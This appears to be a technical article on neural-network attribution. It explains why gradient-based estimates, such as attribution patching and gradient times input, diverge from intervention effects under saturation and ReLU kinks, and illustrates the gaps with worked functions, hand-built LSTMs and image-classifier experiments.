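# Disagreement between gradient and intervention attributions as a sign of saturation and non-smoothness in neural networks

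## Gradient estimates, intervention effects and the gap between them

Attribution means scoring the parts of a neural network's computation by how much each contributed to a particular output. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers mostly use the same techniques whether they are scoring input features, such as pixels or words, or units inside the network. The word "component" can therefore refer to an input feature, a neuron, a larger unit or a connection between two units.

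Researchers commonly score a component in one of two ways. They can change the component, run the network again and record how far the output moves. Or they can compute the gradient, which is the rate at which the output responds to a very small change in the component, and multiply it by the size of the full change. The gradient method takes much less compute, but it only estimates the effect that rerunning the network measures. The two scores differ when the output does not change linearly with the component.

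### Measuring an effect and estimating it

Both routes need a single number read from the output, the metric M. For an image classifier, M might be the score of the class "dog"; for a language model, it might be the difference between the scores of two candidate words. Let a be the component's original value, which can be one number or a long vector, and let δ be the activation change, the replacement value minus the original. With the input and the rest of the computation fixed, apart from whatever depends on the component, M is a function of that component alone. The intervention effect is then

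Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a).

The gradient ∇M(a) holds one slope for each number in a, taken at the original value. The gradient estimate extends those slopes over the whole change:

Δ̂ = ∇M(a) · δ,

where the dot means multiplying entry by entry and adding up. The disagreement is E = Δ − Δ̂. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, use the same notation for language models, but nothing in it depends on the type of network.

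Early interventions on image classifiers changed the input. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used occlusion, moving a grey square across a photograph and recording the classifier's output at each position. When the square covered a dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply. Ablation is the equivalent inside the network. The researcher sets an activation to zero or some neutral value and lets the later layers recompute. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) similarly intervened on single neurons and larger units of language models, and found that a small part of the network accounted for most of the gender bias they studied.

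Gradient methods for images are about as old. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, approximated a classifier's score near a given image by a linear function and took the size of the slope at each pixel as that pixel's importance. Computing the resulting saliency map takes one backward pass, the sweep from output to input that computes gradients. The map ranks pixels by sensitivity and contains no δ, so it doesn't specify how much each pixel changes. Gradient times input supplies a δ by multiplying each slope by the pixel's own value. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, point out that this is a first-order estimate relative to a reference of all zeros. In the notation above, δ = −a, and gradient times input equals −Δ̂, the estimated drop in M from setting the pixel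 to zero.

### Patching in language models

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a logit, an unnormalised score, for every token that could come next. Most current language models are transformers, and a few of their parts matter for attribution:

- The residual stream is a running vector at each token position, to which every layer adds its output.
- An attention head moves information from one position to another.
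- A query is the vector a head computes at the receiving position.
- A key is the vector a head computes at each position it might draw from; the dot product of query and key is their match score.
- Softmax converts the match scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the head mixes information from the positions in those proportions.
- An MLP neuron (for multilayer perceptron, the other main type of layer) takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream at one position and passes it through a fixed curve. One such curve is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone.

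Activation patching is an intervention suited to such models. It replaces a component's activation with its value on another prompt, instead of with zero. Ideally, the two prompts differ in a single detail. The standard example is indirect object identification. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", the right continuation is "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, explained how GPT-2 small, an early model with 124 million parameters, performs the task with 26 attention heads in seven classes. The model's accuracy on the task was only 79.7% in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

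In activation patching, a researcher runs the prompt above (the clean prompt) and stores every activation. The researcher then runs a corrupted prompt, whose second half contains "Mary gave the bag to" so that the answer becomes "John". During this run, the researcher replaces one component's activation with its stored clean value and lets everything after it recompute. The metric is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". If patching raises the metric, the component carried information about which name was repeated. Components that only encode that the text is English, or that a name should come next, behave alike on both prompts, so patching them usually has little effect on the metric.

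The other recurring task is greater-than. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, prompted GPT-2 small with sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where a valid two-digit continuation is above 32. They found that the last MLP layers raise the probability of the valid years. A corrupted prompt changes the start year, and with it the set of valid endings.

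Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, a write-up of work begun at the AI company Anthropic, proposed estimating all these patches from gradients. The procedure is short:

1. Run the clean prompt and store the activations.
2. Run the corrupted prompt and store those as well.
3. Run one backward pass from the metric on the corrupted prompt, and store the gradient with respect to every activation (training uses gradients with respect to the weights).
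4. For each component, subtract the corrupted activation from the clean one, multiply by the gradient, and sum.

The last step gives Δ̂, where a is the corrupted value. The gradient must always come from the run that the researcher alters, so when patching runs the other way, from corrupted into clean, it must come from the clean run.

In Nanda's comparison on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, the estimate tracked activation patching well for head outputs, queries and keys, but badly for whole residual streams and the first MLP layer. Nanda reasons that a linear approximation works for small changes, and replacing an entire residual stream is a large change. The comparison covered one task in one small model, and Nanda presents the method as a way to find hypotheses for stricter tests. The estimate is also additive by construction, so the score of an attention layer's output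 equals the sum of its heads' scores. Intervention effects need not add up this way. If two heads back each other up, intervening on either one alone can have a negligible effect, while intervening on both can have a large one.

### What a full sweep costs

Activation patching needs a separate forward pass, one run of the network from input to output, for each component. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) report that the language model Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron nodes on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, counting each neuron separately at each position. This matches the dimensions in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), since 80 layers × 32,768 neurons per layer (4 × 8,192) × 1,024 positions is about 2.7 billion. At a hypothetical hundred forward passes a second, patching every node would take around ten months for one pair of prompts, and a reliable score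 averages over many pairs.

Attribution patching needs two forward passes and one backward pass, regardless of the number of components. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much compute as a forward pass, so the total is equivalent to about four forward passes. For GPT-2 XL, Nanda estimates a 30,000-fold reduction in compute when patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt.

As a sensible compromise, Kramár and colleagues recommend ranking components by the absolute size of Δ̂ and then running real interventions from the top of the list. The interventions expose false positives, but this method is much less effective at catching false negatives, components with a large Δ and a small Δ̂, because they rank so low that the researcher stops before reaching them.

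### The path between the two values

The relation between Δ and Δ̂ follows from moving the component gradually. At a fraction t of the way from the original value to the replacement, the component has the value a + tδ. By the chain rule, M is then changing at the rate ∇M(a + tδ) · δ. Adding up that rate over the whole path gives the total change, which is the fundamental theorem of calculus:

Δ = ∫₀¹ ∇M(a + tδ) · δ dt.

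The gradient estimate is the same integral with the gradient frozen at its starting value. Subtracting one from the other leaves

E = ∫₀¹ [∇M(a + tδ) − ∇M(a)] · δ dt.

So E is the average difference between the slope and its starting value along the path from a to a + δ. If E differs from zero by more than rounding error, the slope in the direction of δ must have changed somewhere on that path, whatever the architecture. At some point it must have differed from its starting value by at least |E|, because an average cannot exceed the largest value in it.

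Δ and Δ̂ can agree even when the path is strongly curved, because the slope can rise above its starting value on one stretch and fall below it on another, and the two deviations can cancel. E also doesn't show where the slope changes, since a sharp bend halfway along and a gentle curve throughout can give the same value.

Papers differ on how smooth M has to be for this. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, require the function to be continuous and differentiable almost everywhere, which they say holds for networks built from ReLUs, sigmoids and pooling. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) is stricter, requiring the gradient to exist and be continuous throughout the region, and notes that ReLU and max networks can violate this. In practice the difference rarely matters, because a straight path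 through a ReLU network normally crosses only finitely many kinks, which add nothing to the integral. The exception is a path that runs along a kink, for example when a network takes the maximum of two inputs that stay equal the whole way.

Where the gradient is itself differentiable, integration by parts gives a second form:

E = ∫₀¹ (1 − t) δᵀH(a + tδ)δ dt.

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of M, and δᵀHδ is the curvature along the activation change. The factor (1 − t) gives most weight to curvature near the original value, because a slope that changes early affects more of the remaining path. If the curvature is constant, E is ½δᵀHδ, and Zhang and Wang build their analysis on that term plus a remainder. This form fails at a ReLU kink, where the slope jumps but the second derivative is zero on either side.

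The identity also suggests a remedy, which is to replace the frozen gradient by the average gradient on the path. This is integrated gradients, the method Sundararajan and colleagues introduced. For the i-th entry of a, the score is

IGᵢ = δᵢ × ∫₀¹ ∂M/∂aᵢ (a + tδ) dt,

and the scores of all entries add up to Δ, a property called completeness. A computer replaces the integral by a sum over points on the path, and Sundararajan and colleagues put the cost at 20 to 300 calls to the network. If only one component moves, its total score equals its intervention effect, up to the error from using finitely many points. In the original method, though, all input features move together from a baseline, such as a black image, to the actual input. Completeness then fixes only the sum over features, and one feature's share is in general not what a researcher would measure by replacing that feature alone.

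### Saturated and non-smooth regions

Much of a transformer is linear. Nanda lists five places where it is not: the attention softmax, the activation functions of the MLP neurons, the multiplication of attention weights by value vectors, the normalisation of the residual stream, and the final softmax over tokens. A disagreement between the gradient estimate and the intervention effect has to come from one of these, or from the metric if that is non-linear. The disagreement depends on where the component starts on the non-linear curve and where the patch moves it.

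A saturated region is a range of values in which small changes hardly affect the output, though a larger change would. The attention weight on one position can saturate in this way. Kramár and colleagues note that when only one key varies, the softmax reduces to a sigmoid of that key's match score. The sigmoid is nearly flat where its value is close to 0 or 1, and steep in between. If a patch moves the score from the upper flat part down the slope, Δ is large but Δ̂ is near zero, because the tangent at the starting point is almost flat. If the patch starts on the steep part and ends on a flat part, Δ̂ overestimates the effect. Nanda considers this second error tolerable because it only produces false positives.

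A non-smooth region is a range in which the gradient jumps or changes quickly, so its value at one point is a poor guide to its value nearby. Shrikumar and colleagues plot the simplest case, a single ReLU with a bias of −10. The output is zero until the input reaches 10, then rises with a slope of one. Inputs just below and just above 10 therefore have almost the same output, but their gradients are 0 and 1. A curve with no kink can cause the same problem if it bends over a range that is short compared with the patch size δ, so smoothness in this sense depends on the patch as well as the network.

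The categories overlap, because the flat part of the ReLU is also a saturated region and any path that leaves a flat region must pass through a bend. To tell the cases apart, one has to check whether the gradient at the original value is near zero, and usually compute gradients at other points on the path as well.

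## Saturation, kinks and false agreement in functions worked by hand

Functions of one variable are enough to show the main ways a gradient estimate and an intervention effect can differ or agree by accident. The component is a single number x, and the metric is the function's value F(x). The table covers four such functions, with both directions of replacement.

| Function | Original → replacement | Estimate Δ̂ | Effect Δ | Disagreement E | Pattern |
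|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped ramp, 1 − max(0, 1 − x) | 2 → 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | miss |
| | 0 → 2 | 2 | 1 | −1 | overestimate |
| Smooth version, 1 − exp(−5x) | 1 → 0 | −0.034 | −0.993 | −0.960 | miss |
| | 0 → 1 | 5 | 0.993 | −4.007 | overestimate |
| Absolute value of x | 0.01 → −0.99 | −1 | 0.98 | 1.98 | wrong sign |
| | −0.99 → 0.01 | −1 | −0.98 | 0.02 | near agreement |
| Line with a bump, t + sin²(πt) | 0 → 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | false agreement |
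| | 1 → 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | false agreement |

### A plateau approached from either side

The clipped ramp comes from Sundararajan and colleagues, who used it to show that a gradient can assign zero to an input that matters. The function equals x below x = 1 and stays at 1 from there on. Suppose the original value is 2 and the replacement is 0, so δ = −2. The slope at 2 is zero, so the estimate is zero, which is a false negative because the output falls from 1 to 0.

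If the input instead starts at 0 and is replaced with 2, the slope is 1 and δ = 2, so the estimate is 2. The effect is only 1, because the output stops rising halfway. The function and the two values are the same as before, but the gradient is taken at the other end, so the error is now an overestimate by a factor of two.

E is −1 both times. The ramp is concave, meaning that its slope never increases as x grows, so a tangent drawn at any point lies on or above the curve. The estimate is therefore never below the value F reaches, whichever way x moves, and E is never positive. For a convex function the inequality reverses and E is never negative. If E is positive in one direction and negative in the other, the curve must bend both ways somewhere between the two values of x.

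Hidden units saturate in the same way. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, describe a network that doubles its input to get y and then clips y at 1. At an input of 1 the hidden unit y has the value 2, and its gradient is zero. Returning the input to 0 takes y from 2 to 0 and the output from 1 to 0, which is the first row of the table. (The paper prints the clip as max(y, 1), but the values it states require min(y, 1).)

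The smooth version, 1 − exp(−5x), is a worked example in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026). Its slope, 5 exp(−5x), falls from 5 at x = 0 to 0.034 at x = 1. The gradient estimate of the change in output is therefore about 29 times too small going from 1 to 0 and about five times too large going from 0 to 1. The curve has no kink, so the failure doesn't depend on one. The gradient at the saturated end isn't exactly zero, so a search for components with zero gradient would miss this one.

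### A kink just past the starting point

The absolute value of x has a slope of −1 below zero and +1 above it. At x = 0.01 the slope is +1, so for δ = −1 the gradient estimate is a drop of 1. The true output drops by 0.01 until it reaches the kink at zero, then climbs for the remaining 99% of the path and finishes 0.98 higher than it began. The estimate is about the right size but has the wrong sign. Nothing at the starting point reveals this error, since the gradient there is large and any indicator built on the second derivative is zero.

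In the reverse direction, from −0.99 to 0.01, the slope is −1 for 99% of the way, so the estimate is almost perfect and E is only 0.02. A researcher who ran the comparison only in that direction would conclude that the component behaves linearly.

### Agreement that hides a bump

The last function, t + sin²(πt), is a straight line with a bump of height 1 added in the middle. It rises from 0 at t = 0 to 1 at t = 1, so the effect is 1. Its slope is 1 + π sin(2πt), which is 1 at the start, so the estimate is also 1. Reversing the replacement gives −1 for both. The gradient is also 1 at the midpoint and at the far end, so computing it there would not reveal the bump either.

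Between those points the slope rises to 4.14 a quarter of the way and falls to −2.14 at three quarters, and the two deviations cancel exactly. But if the researcher replaces the value only halfway, setting t to 0.5, the output changes by 1.5, while the straight line gives 0.5.

Agreement also applies only to the replacement that the researcher chose. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, take a ReLU applied to x₁ + x₂ − 2 and move both inputs from −1 to 0. The sum stays below the ReLU's threshold throughout, so the gradient, the integrated gradients and the change in output are all zero. Raising x₁ to 2.1 with x₂ at 0 gives an output of 0.1. Pramanik and colleagues count this as a failure of integrated gradients. That seems too harsh, because zero is the right answer for the move from −1 to 0. The mistake is to assume that zero also holds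 for every other move, much as it would be a mistake to call an input irrelevant when a second input suffices alone.

### Reversing the replacement

The table suggests running every comparison in both directions, and half of that check needs no intervention. Write b for the replacement value a + δ. On a fixed function the effect of going from a to b is exactly the opposite of the effect of going back. If the function is straight between them, the two estimates must cancel as well. Their sum is

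Δ̂(a→b) + Δ̂(b→a) = [∇M(a) − ∇M(b)] · δ.

This is 2 for the ramp, 4.97 for the smooth version and −2 for the absolute value. A non-zero sum proves that the slope in the direction of δ differs between the two ends, but a sum of zero doesn't prove that the estimates are accurate. The sum is zero for the line with a bump, and also for a sigmoid between −10 and 10, which is nearly flat at both ends. For the sigmoid, the estimate in each direction is about 0.0009 in size, while the output changes by almost exactly 1, so the two estimates are consistent with each other but both miss the effect.

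A researcher can reverse a patch in a language model in two ways. The first is to swap the roles of the clean and corrupted prompts. Attribution patching has already stored both forward passes, so this takes one more backward pass for all components together. But the rest of the network now runs on the other prompt, which makes M a different function of the component, so the two effects no longer have to cancel. The second is an exact reversal, which keeps the original prompt, inserts the replacement value and takes the gradient there. This requires a separate forward and backward pass for each component, so it is better suited to a shortlist, after swapping prompts has been used to screen the components.

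### Replacing part of the way

A partial replacement sets the component to a + tδ for some fraction t and compares the measured change with tΔ̂. On a straight function the two match at every t. The four functions give quite different results at the halfway point:

- On the ramp from 2 to 0, both numbers are 0, because the value has only just reached the edge of the plateau. The entire effect falls in the second half.
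- On the smooth version from 1 to 0, the output has moved by −0.075, about 8% of the full effect.
- On the absolute value from 0.01 to −0.99, the output has risen by 0.48, where the line gives a fall of 0.5.
- On the line with a bump, the change is 1.5 against 0.5.

So one halfway replacement catches the false agreement that reversal misses, but the first half of the ramp would still pass as perfectly linear. A halfway replacement can also miss bumps. The function t + sin²(2πt) has two, but it touches the straight line between them at t = 0.5, so the replacement gives exactly the expected 0.5. Testing several unevenly spaced fractions is safer than testing one, and each takes only one forward pass.

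Researchers already make this measurement in language models for another purpose. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) studies activation ranges over which the output hardly changes. It takes the residual stream activations after the first layer on two prompts, A and B, replaces A with A + α(B − A) at 50 evenly spaced values of α between 0 and 1, and records how far the activations after the last layer move. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) describes such flat stretches as activation plateaus, where small perturbations to activations that arise on ordinary text cause little change downstream. A patch that starts on a plateau and ends beyond it has the same shape as the clipped ramp from 2 to 0, so misses of this kind are a realistic worry.

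Activations are vectors, which adds a complication that functions of one variable don't have, because the point halfway between two vectors is usually shorter than either. If the two have equal length and are at right angles, the midpoint is 29% shorter. The network may then be responding to the unusual length as well as to the change of direction. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* avoids mixing the two effects by rotating the activation at constant length. However, the rotated activations do not lie on the straight path from a to a + δ, so the results can't be compared directly with tΔ̂.

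### Averaging the gradient

Integrated gradients repairs the ramp, its smooth version and the absolute value, because it uses the average slope on the path:

- On the ramp the slope is 0 for half the path and 1 for the other half, whichever way x moves. The average is ½. Multiplied by δ, it gives −1 from 2 to 0 and +1 from 0 to 2.
- On the smooth version, as Sarpong and Commey show, integrating 5 exp(−5x) from 0 to 1 gives 1 − exp(−5), or 0.993.
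- On the absolute value from 0.01 to −0.99, the slope is +1 for 1% of the path and −1 for 99%. The average is −0.98, and multiplying by δ = −1 gives +0.98.

*Integrated Decision Gradients* (Walker, Jha and colleagues, 2023) restates the ramp example with an integrated gradient of 2. The correct value is 1, because completeness requires the integrated gradient to equal the change in the output. The value 2 is the ordinary gradient estimate taken at x = 0.

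These are exact integrals. In practice, Sundararajan and colleagues use a sum over m evenly spaced points between the baseline and the input, including the input. With m = 1, the sum uses only the gradient at the input, so on the ramp from 0 to 2 it returns zero, the same error as before. For any larger odd m, the sum is 1 − 1/m, so it takes 21 points to come within the 5% tolerance that Sundararajan and colleagues suggest. The sum converges more slowly on the smooth version. Ten points give 0.766 instead of 0.993, and the error drops below 5% only at 50 points.

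For the line with a bump, by contrast, the sum is exactly 1 for every m, because the sine terms at evenly spaced points cancel. This is also the correct total, so the completeness check passes even with one point. With one or two points, every sampled gradient equals 1, and the function looks straight. With four points, the gradients are 4.14, 1, −2.14 and 1, which still average 1. A researcher therefore has to look at the separate gradients, not just their average, to see that the slope changes sign. Even then, any fixed grid will miss the bumps in some functions. For example, the slope of t + sin²(5πt) is 1 at all eleven multiples of 0.1 from 0 to 1.

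When many features move together, the completeness check can also miss errors in the scores of separate features, because those errors can offset each other in the total. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the gap between the summed scores and the change in output equals the numerical error in the integral of the total. Because errors can offset each other, *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) treats this gap as a lower bound on the true error. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) checks the total separately from the contributions of individual paths through the network. On 1,012 images, the total was already within 1% of the output change at the smallest number of steps tried. The path contributions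 were compared with values from 512 steps, and at 64 steps their errors were at least a hundred times smaller than a typical contribution.

The number of steps needed depends heavily on the network. In *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains graph-based models of the Earth system, scores from four steps correlated well with those from eight. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) used 500 steps for language models from the Falcon, Llama and Mistral families and 1,000 for a Qwen model, which converged more slowly. The fact that a step count worked for one model is therefore weak evidence that it will work for another.

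### Reading a miss, an overestimate or a wrong sign

Each pattern follows from how the slope at the starting point compares with the average slope along the path, and functions with different shapes can produce the same comparison.

When the gradient estimate misses an effect, the function is much flatter at the starting value than it is on average. This can happen on a plateau or at the bottom of a bowl. For x² from 0 to 1, the estimate is 0 and the effect is 1, although the slope is zero only at x = 0. Taking the gradient again at a slightly different value distinguishes these cases. The ramp's slope is still zero at 1.9, while the slope of x² is already 0.2 at 0.1.

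An overestimate means the function is steeper at the start than on average over the whole move. On the ramp from 0 to 2, the cause is a plateau at the far end. A threshold just behind the starting point has the same effect. Shrikumar and colleagues evaluate their ReLU with a bias of −10 at an input of 10 + ε, where ε is a small positive number. Gradient times input assigns the input 10 + ε, although the output is only ε. With ε = 0.1, setting the input to zero lowers the output by 0.1, but the estimated drop is 10.1. The gradient is right only for the first 0.1 of the move, because the ReLU is inactive and its output is flat after that.

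A wrong sign is more informative, because it requires the slope to reverse somewhere on the path. Saturation like the ramp's doesn't reverse the slope, so it can't be the whole explanation. The slope can reverse without a kink. For x², which is smooth everywhere, the estimate for a move from 0.25 to −0.75 is −0.5 and the effect is +0.5.

An attribution score that leaves out the activation change can appear to have the wrong sign even in a linear network. Dhamdhere and colleagues show this for internal influence, an earlier measure that averages the gradient along the path without multiplying by δ. Their network outputs −x, and x moves from 0 to 1. The gradient of the output with respect to a hidden unit that carries −x is +1 throughout, so the unit's internal influence is +1, while the output falls by 1. Multiplying by the unit's change, −1, gives the correct value of −1.

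## Input features in hand-built LSTMs and image classifiers

A zero gradient in a trained network is ambiguous, because the input may be irrelevant or the network may be saturated. Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, removed the ambiguity by choosing every weight by hand. The networks are LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a sequence one symbol at a time and keep a running memory called the cell state. At step t the cell state becomes

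c(t) = f(t) · c(t−1) + i(t) · g(t).

Here g(t) is a new value, the forget gate f(t) sets how much old memory the cell keeps, and the input gate i(t) sets how much of the new value it adds. The gates are sigmoids, and g(t) is a tanh, which has the same S shape but runs from −1 to 1. Both curves are flat at their ends, so they are easy to saturate on purpose.

### A counter with known weights

Hao's simplest network decides whether a string contains more a's than b's. Its single memory cell is a counter that adds v for each a and subtracts v for each b, where v = tanh(u) and u is a weight. The gates are fully open, with the constant value σ(m), where σ is the sigmoid and m = 50. The score for "True" is the tanh of the counter, and it exceeds the constant score for "False" exactly when the counter is at least v.

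A larger network checks whether a string contains an *a* followed at any distance by a *b*, or one of three other pairs. Four of its counters record how often each letter has occurred, and three record letters that complete a pair. When the network reads a *b*, the input gate of the relevant counter is σ(2mh − m), where h is the tanh of the *a* counter's value. If no *a* has occurred, h is 0 and the gate is shut. After one *a*, h is tanh(v), and the gate opens if tanh(v) exceeds ½.

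The string "accb" contains such a pair. Hao varied u from 0.6 to 64 and showed the resulting heatmaps as colours. The network is small enough to work out the numbers from its weights, and the formulas reproduce Hao's reported scores. In the table, the estimated drop is gradient times input. Occlusion measures the actual drop by replacing a letter's vector with zeros. Removing either the a or the b takes the score to zero.

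| Weight u | Score of "True" | Estimated drop for a | Estimated drop for b | Actual drop for either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.151 | 3.46 | 0.12 | 0.151 |
| 0.7 | 0.533 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.533 |
| 0.8 | 0.581 | 0.004 | 0.30 | 0.581 |
| 1 | 0.642 | 0.000008 | 0.25 | 0.642 |
| 4 | 0.761 | about 0 | 0.002 | 0.761 |
| 8 | 0.762 | about 0 | 0.0000015 | 0.762 |

Between u = 0.6 and u = 0.8, the estimate for a goes from 23 times too large to about 150 times too small. The a acts through the gate, which is 28% open at u = 0.6, where its curve is steep, and 99.97% open at u = 0.8. The b acts mainly through the tanh, so its estimate stays within a factor of three of the true value up to u = 1 and shrinks toward zero only at larger u. At u = 8, Hao reports an all-zero heatmap for gradient times input, counting anything within 0.00001 of zero as zero.

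According to the formulas, the networks in this sweep are identical classifiers only from u = 0.7 upwards, though Hao describes them all as identical. At u = 0.6, the score for "False" is 0.245 and the network gets "accb" wrong.

Integrated gradients, with zeros as the baseline, still gave non-zero scores at u = 64. Hao concludes that they resist saturation much better, but also found that the heatmaps for u = 8, 16 and 64 differed, although v is almost exactly 1 in all three. Exact integration would give about 0.50 to a and 0.26 to b at all three settings. This is because the letters enter the network only as u times the input, so a larger u extends the path into a stretch where nothing changes. The differences probably come from the numerical sum, since at u = 64 nearly all the change happens in the first 5% of the path, which contains few of the evenly spaced points.

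The same explanation fits a third network, which predicts the next closing bracket. All the gradient methods, including integrated gradients, returned zero everywhere on this network. By completeness, exact integrated gradients scores would have to add up to the change in the output, which isn't zero when a bracket is open.

Hao left occlusion out of the saturation sweeps but ran it on example strings, where it has a different weakness. In "aacb", removing one a leaves the other to complete the pair, so occlusion gives both a's an attribution of zero. Gradient times input also gives them zero, because two a's open the gate even further than one. The two methods agree, even though removing both a's would bring the network's score to zero.

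Hao also tested how well each method ranks letters, by repeatedly removing the top-scoring letter until no pair remained. Averaged over 100 strings, the best possible order removed 42.7% of the string, integrated gradients 47.5%, occlusion 61.8%, gradient times input 65.7% and random removal 96.1%. On another network for the same task, which stores its current state instead of counts, occlusion removed 52.6% and integrated gradients 94.9%, close to random. A method that resists saturation in one network can therefore still fail in another that gives the same answers.

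### Blank scores from layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score backwards, giving each term in a sum a share in proportion to its contribution. The a-versus-b counter returns to zero whenever it has read equal numbers of a's and b's. It then contributes nothing to what follows, so LRP assigns zero to every letter up to that point.

To test this explanation, Hao lowered m so that the gates leaked slightly and the counter no longer returned exactly to zero. He used 1,000 random strings, each with at least one balanced prefix, and counted a heatmap as blank if LRP assigned only zeros to that prefix.

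| m | Average counter value when balanced | Accuracy (%) | Blank heatmaps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.00874 | 90.1 | 0.2 |
| 5 | −0.00348 | 96.1 | 2.2 |
| 6 | −0.00132 | 99.8 | 6.5 |
| 7 | −0.000491 | 100.0 | 22.0 |
| 8 | −0.000181 | 100.0 | 42.1 |
| 9 | −0.0000668 | 100.0 | 69.9 |
| 10 | −0.0000246 | 100.0 | 92.3 |
| 11 | −0.00000905 | 100.0 | 98.7 |
| 12 | −0.00000333 | 100.0 | 99.8 |

LRP adds a small constant, here 0.001, to its denominators to avoid dividing by zero. When the counter is well below that constant, LRP passes almost no relevance back through it. Only the networks that make mistakes have few blanks, and the first fully accurate network has 22% blanks.

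These percentages don't measure how often gradients and interventions disagree. The gates in this network are constants that don't depend on the input, so saturating them doesn't distort gradient times input. Hao found that gradient times input, integrated gradients and occlusion all behaved as expected on the counting task.

### One pixel at a time or all together

In image classifiers the correct explanation is unknown, so two methods can differ without either being wrong. In *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) trained a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across an image, on the MNIST handwritten digits. When the network used sigmoid units and the image showed a zero, integrated gradients gave high scores to the empty space inside the digit, but occluding one pixel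 at a time did not.

The empty middle is good evidence for a zero, since a stroke there would suggest another digit, but that doesn't prove the network uses it. Ancona and colleagues therefore removed pixels in the order each method ranked them. Following occlusion's ranking changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels, following the ranking from integrated gradients had the larger effect. According to them, removing any single background pixel matters little, but removing many together lowers the score.

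A sigmoid can produce this effect, as a small example shows. Suppose ten background pixels each have value 1 and the output is σ(2s − 10), where s is their sum. With all ten present, the output is σ(10), which is almost exactly 1.

- Gradient times input gives each pixel 0.00009.
- Occluding one pixel lowers the output by 0.0003.
- Removing all ten lowers it by 0.9999, and integrated gradients give each pixel a tenth of that.

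Occlusion and gradient times input both correctly assign little importance to any single pixel. Integrated gradients instead use a path along which all the pixels change together. A gap between occlusion and integrated gradients is thus evidence that pixels interact, but it doesn't show that the output is nonlinear in any one pixel when the others are held fixed. Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements between attribution methods to differences in path and reference. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

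### The Sensitivity-n test

Ancona and colleagues defined Sensitivity-n to measure this difference systematically. A method satisfies Sensitivity-n if, for every set of n features, their scores add up to the change in output from removing all of them. Occlusion satisfies Sensitivity-1 by construction. Integrated gradients satisfies Sensitivity-n when n is the total number of features, a property also called completeness. They prove that none of the methods they study satisfies Sensitivity-n for every n unless the model is linear, in which case all the methods give the same scores.

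Real networks fail to varying degrees, so the practical test uses a correlation. For each n, the researchers drew 100 random sets of n pixels or words, added up the scores in each set, and correlated the sums with the measured changes. They averaged the correlations over a thousand inputs and varied n from 1 to about 80% of the features. At n = 1, the correlation for gradient times input directly measures how well gradient estimates track interventions.

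Occlusion's correlation fell steadily as n grew in every experiment. The other results depended on the activation function:

- With tanh units in a small fully connected network, gradient times input followed occlusion more closely than the other gradient methods did. The slope at the input was thus close to the average slope along each pixel's path.
- With ReLU units, LRP and gradient times input are mathematically identical.
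- With sigmoid units, or softplus units (a smooth version of ReLU), LRP failed.

The LRP failure happens where the sigmoid is steepest, so saturation doesn't cause it. LRP uses the ratio of a unit's output to its input instead of the slope. At an input of 0.01, a sigmoid's output is about 0.5, so the ratio is about 50, while the slope is 0.25.

Architecture also mattered. A shallow network that classified film reviews was so close to linear that all methods agreed for almost every n. On Inception v3, a large image classifier, the gradient methods often got the sign of a contribution wrong.

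Correlation doesn't measure differences in scale, so it would be perfect even if every gradient estimate were twice the true effect, as on the clipped ramp from 0 to 2. The infidelity score avoids this limitation by using squared errors.

### Many kinks on one path

Saturation usually leaves the gradient near zero. In ReLU networks, gradient attributions can also fail where the gradient is large, because it changes so often as the input changes. Each ReLU is either on or off, and the network is linear as long as none switches. The on-off pattern therefore divides the input space into regions, each with its own gradient. Neighbouring regions differ in exactly one unit, as *Discrete Functional Geometry of ReLU Networks via ReLU Transition Graphs* (2025) sets out formally.

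A replacement can cross many of these boundaries. Suppose the path crosses kink j at fraction tⱼ of the way, and the slope along the path jumps there by sⱼ. Adding up the excess slope over the rest of the path gives

E = Σⱼ (1 − tⱼ) sⱼ.

This is the version of the earlier Hessian formula for functions with kinks. When the input to the absolute value function moves from 0.01 to −0.99, the slope jumps by 2 after 1% of the path, so E = 0.99 × 2 = 1.98. In the reverse direction, the same jump comes after 99% of the path, so E = 0.02. The disagreement therefore depends on how large the jumps are, how early they come, and whether they cancel.

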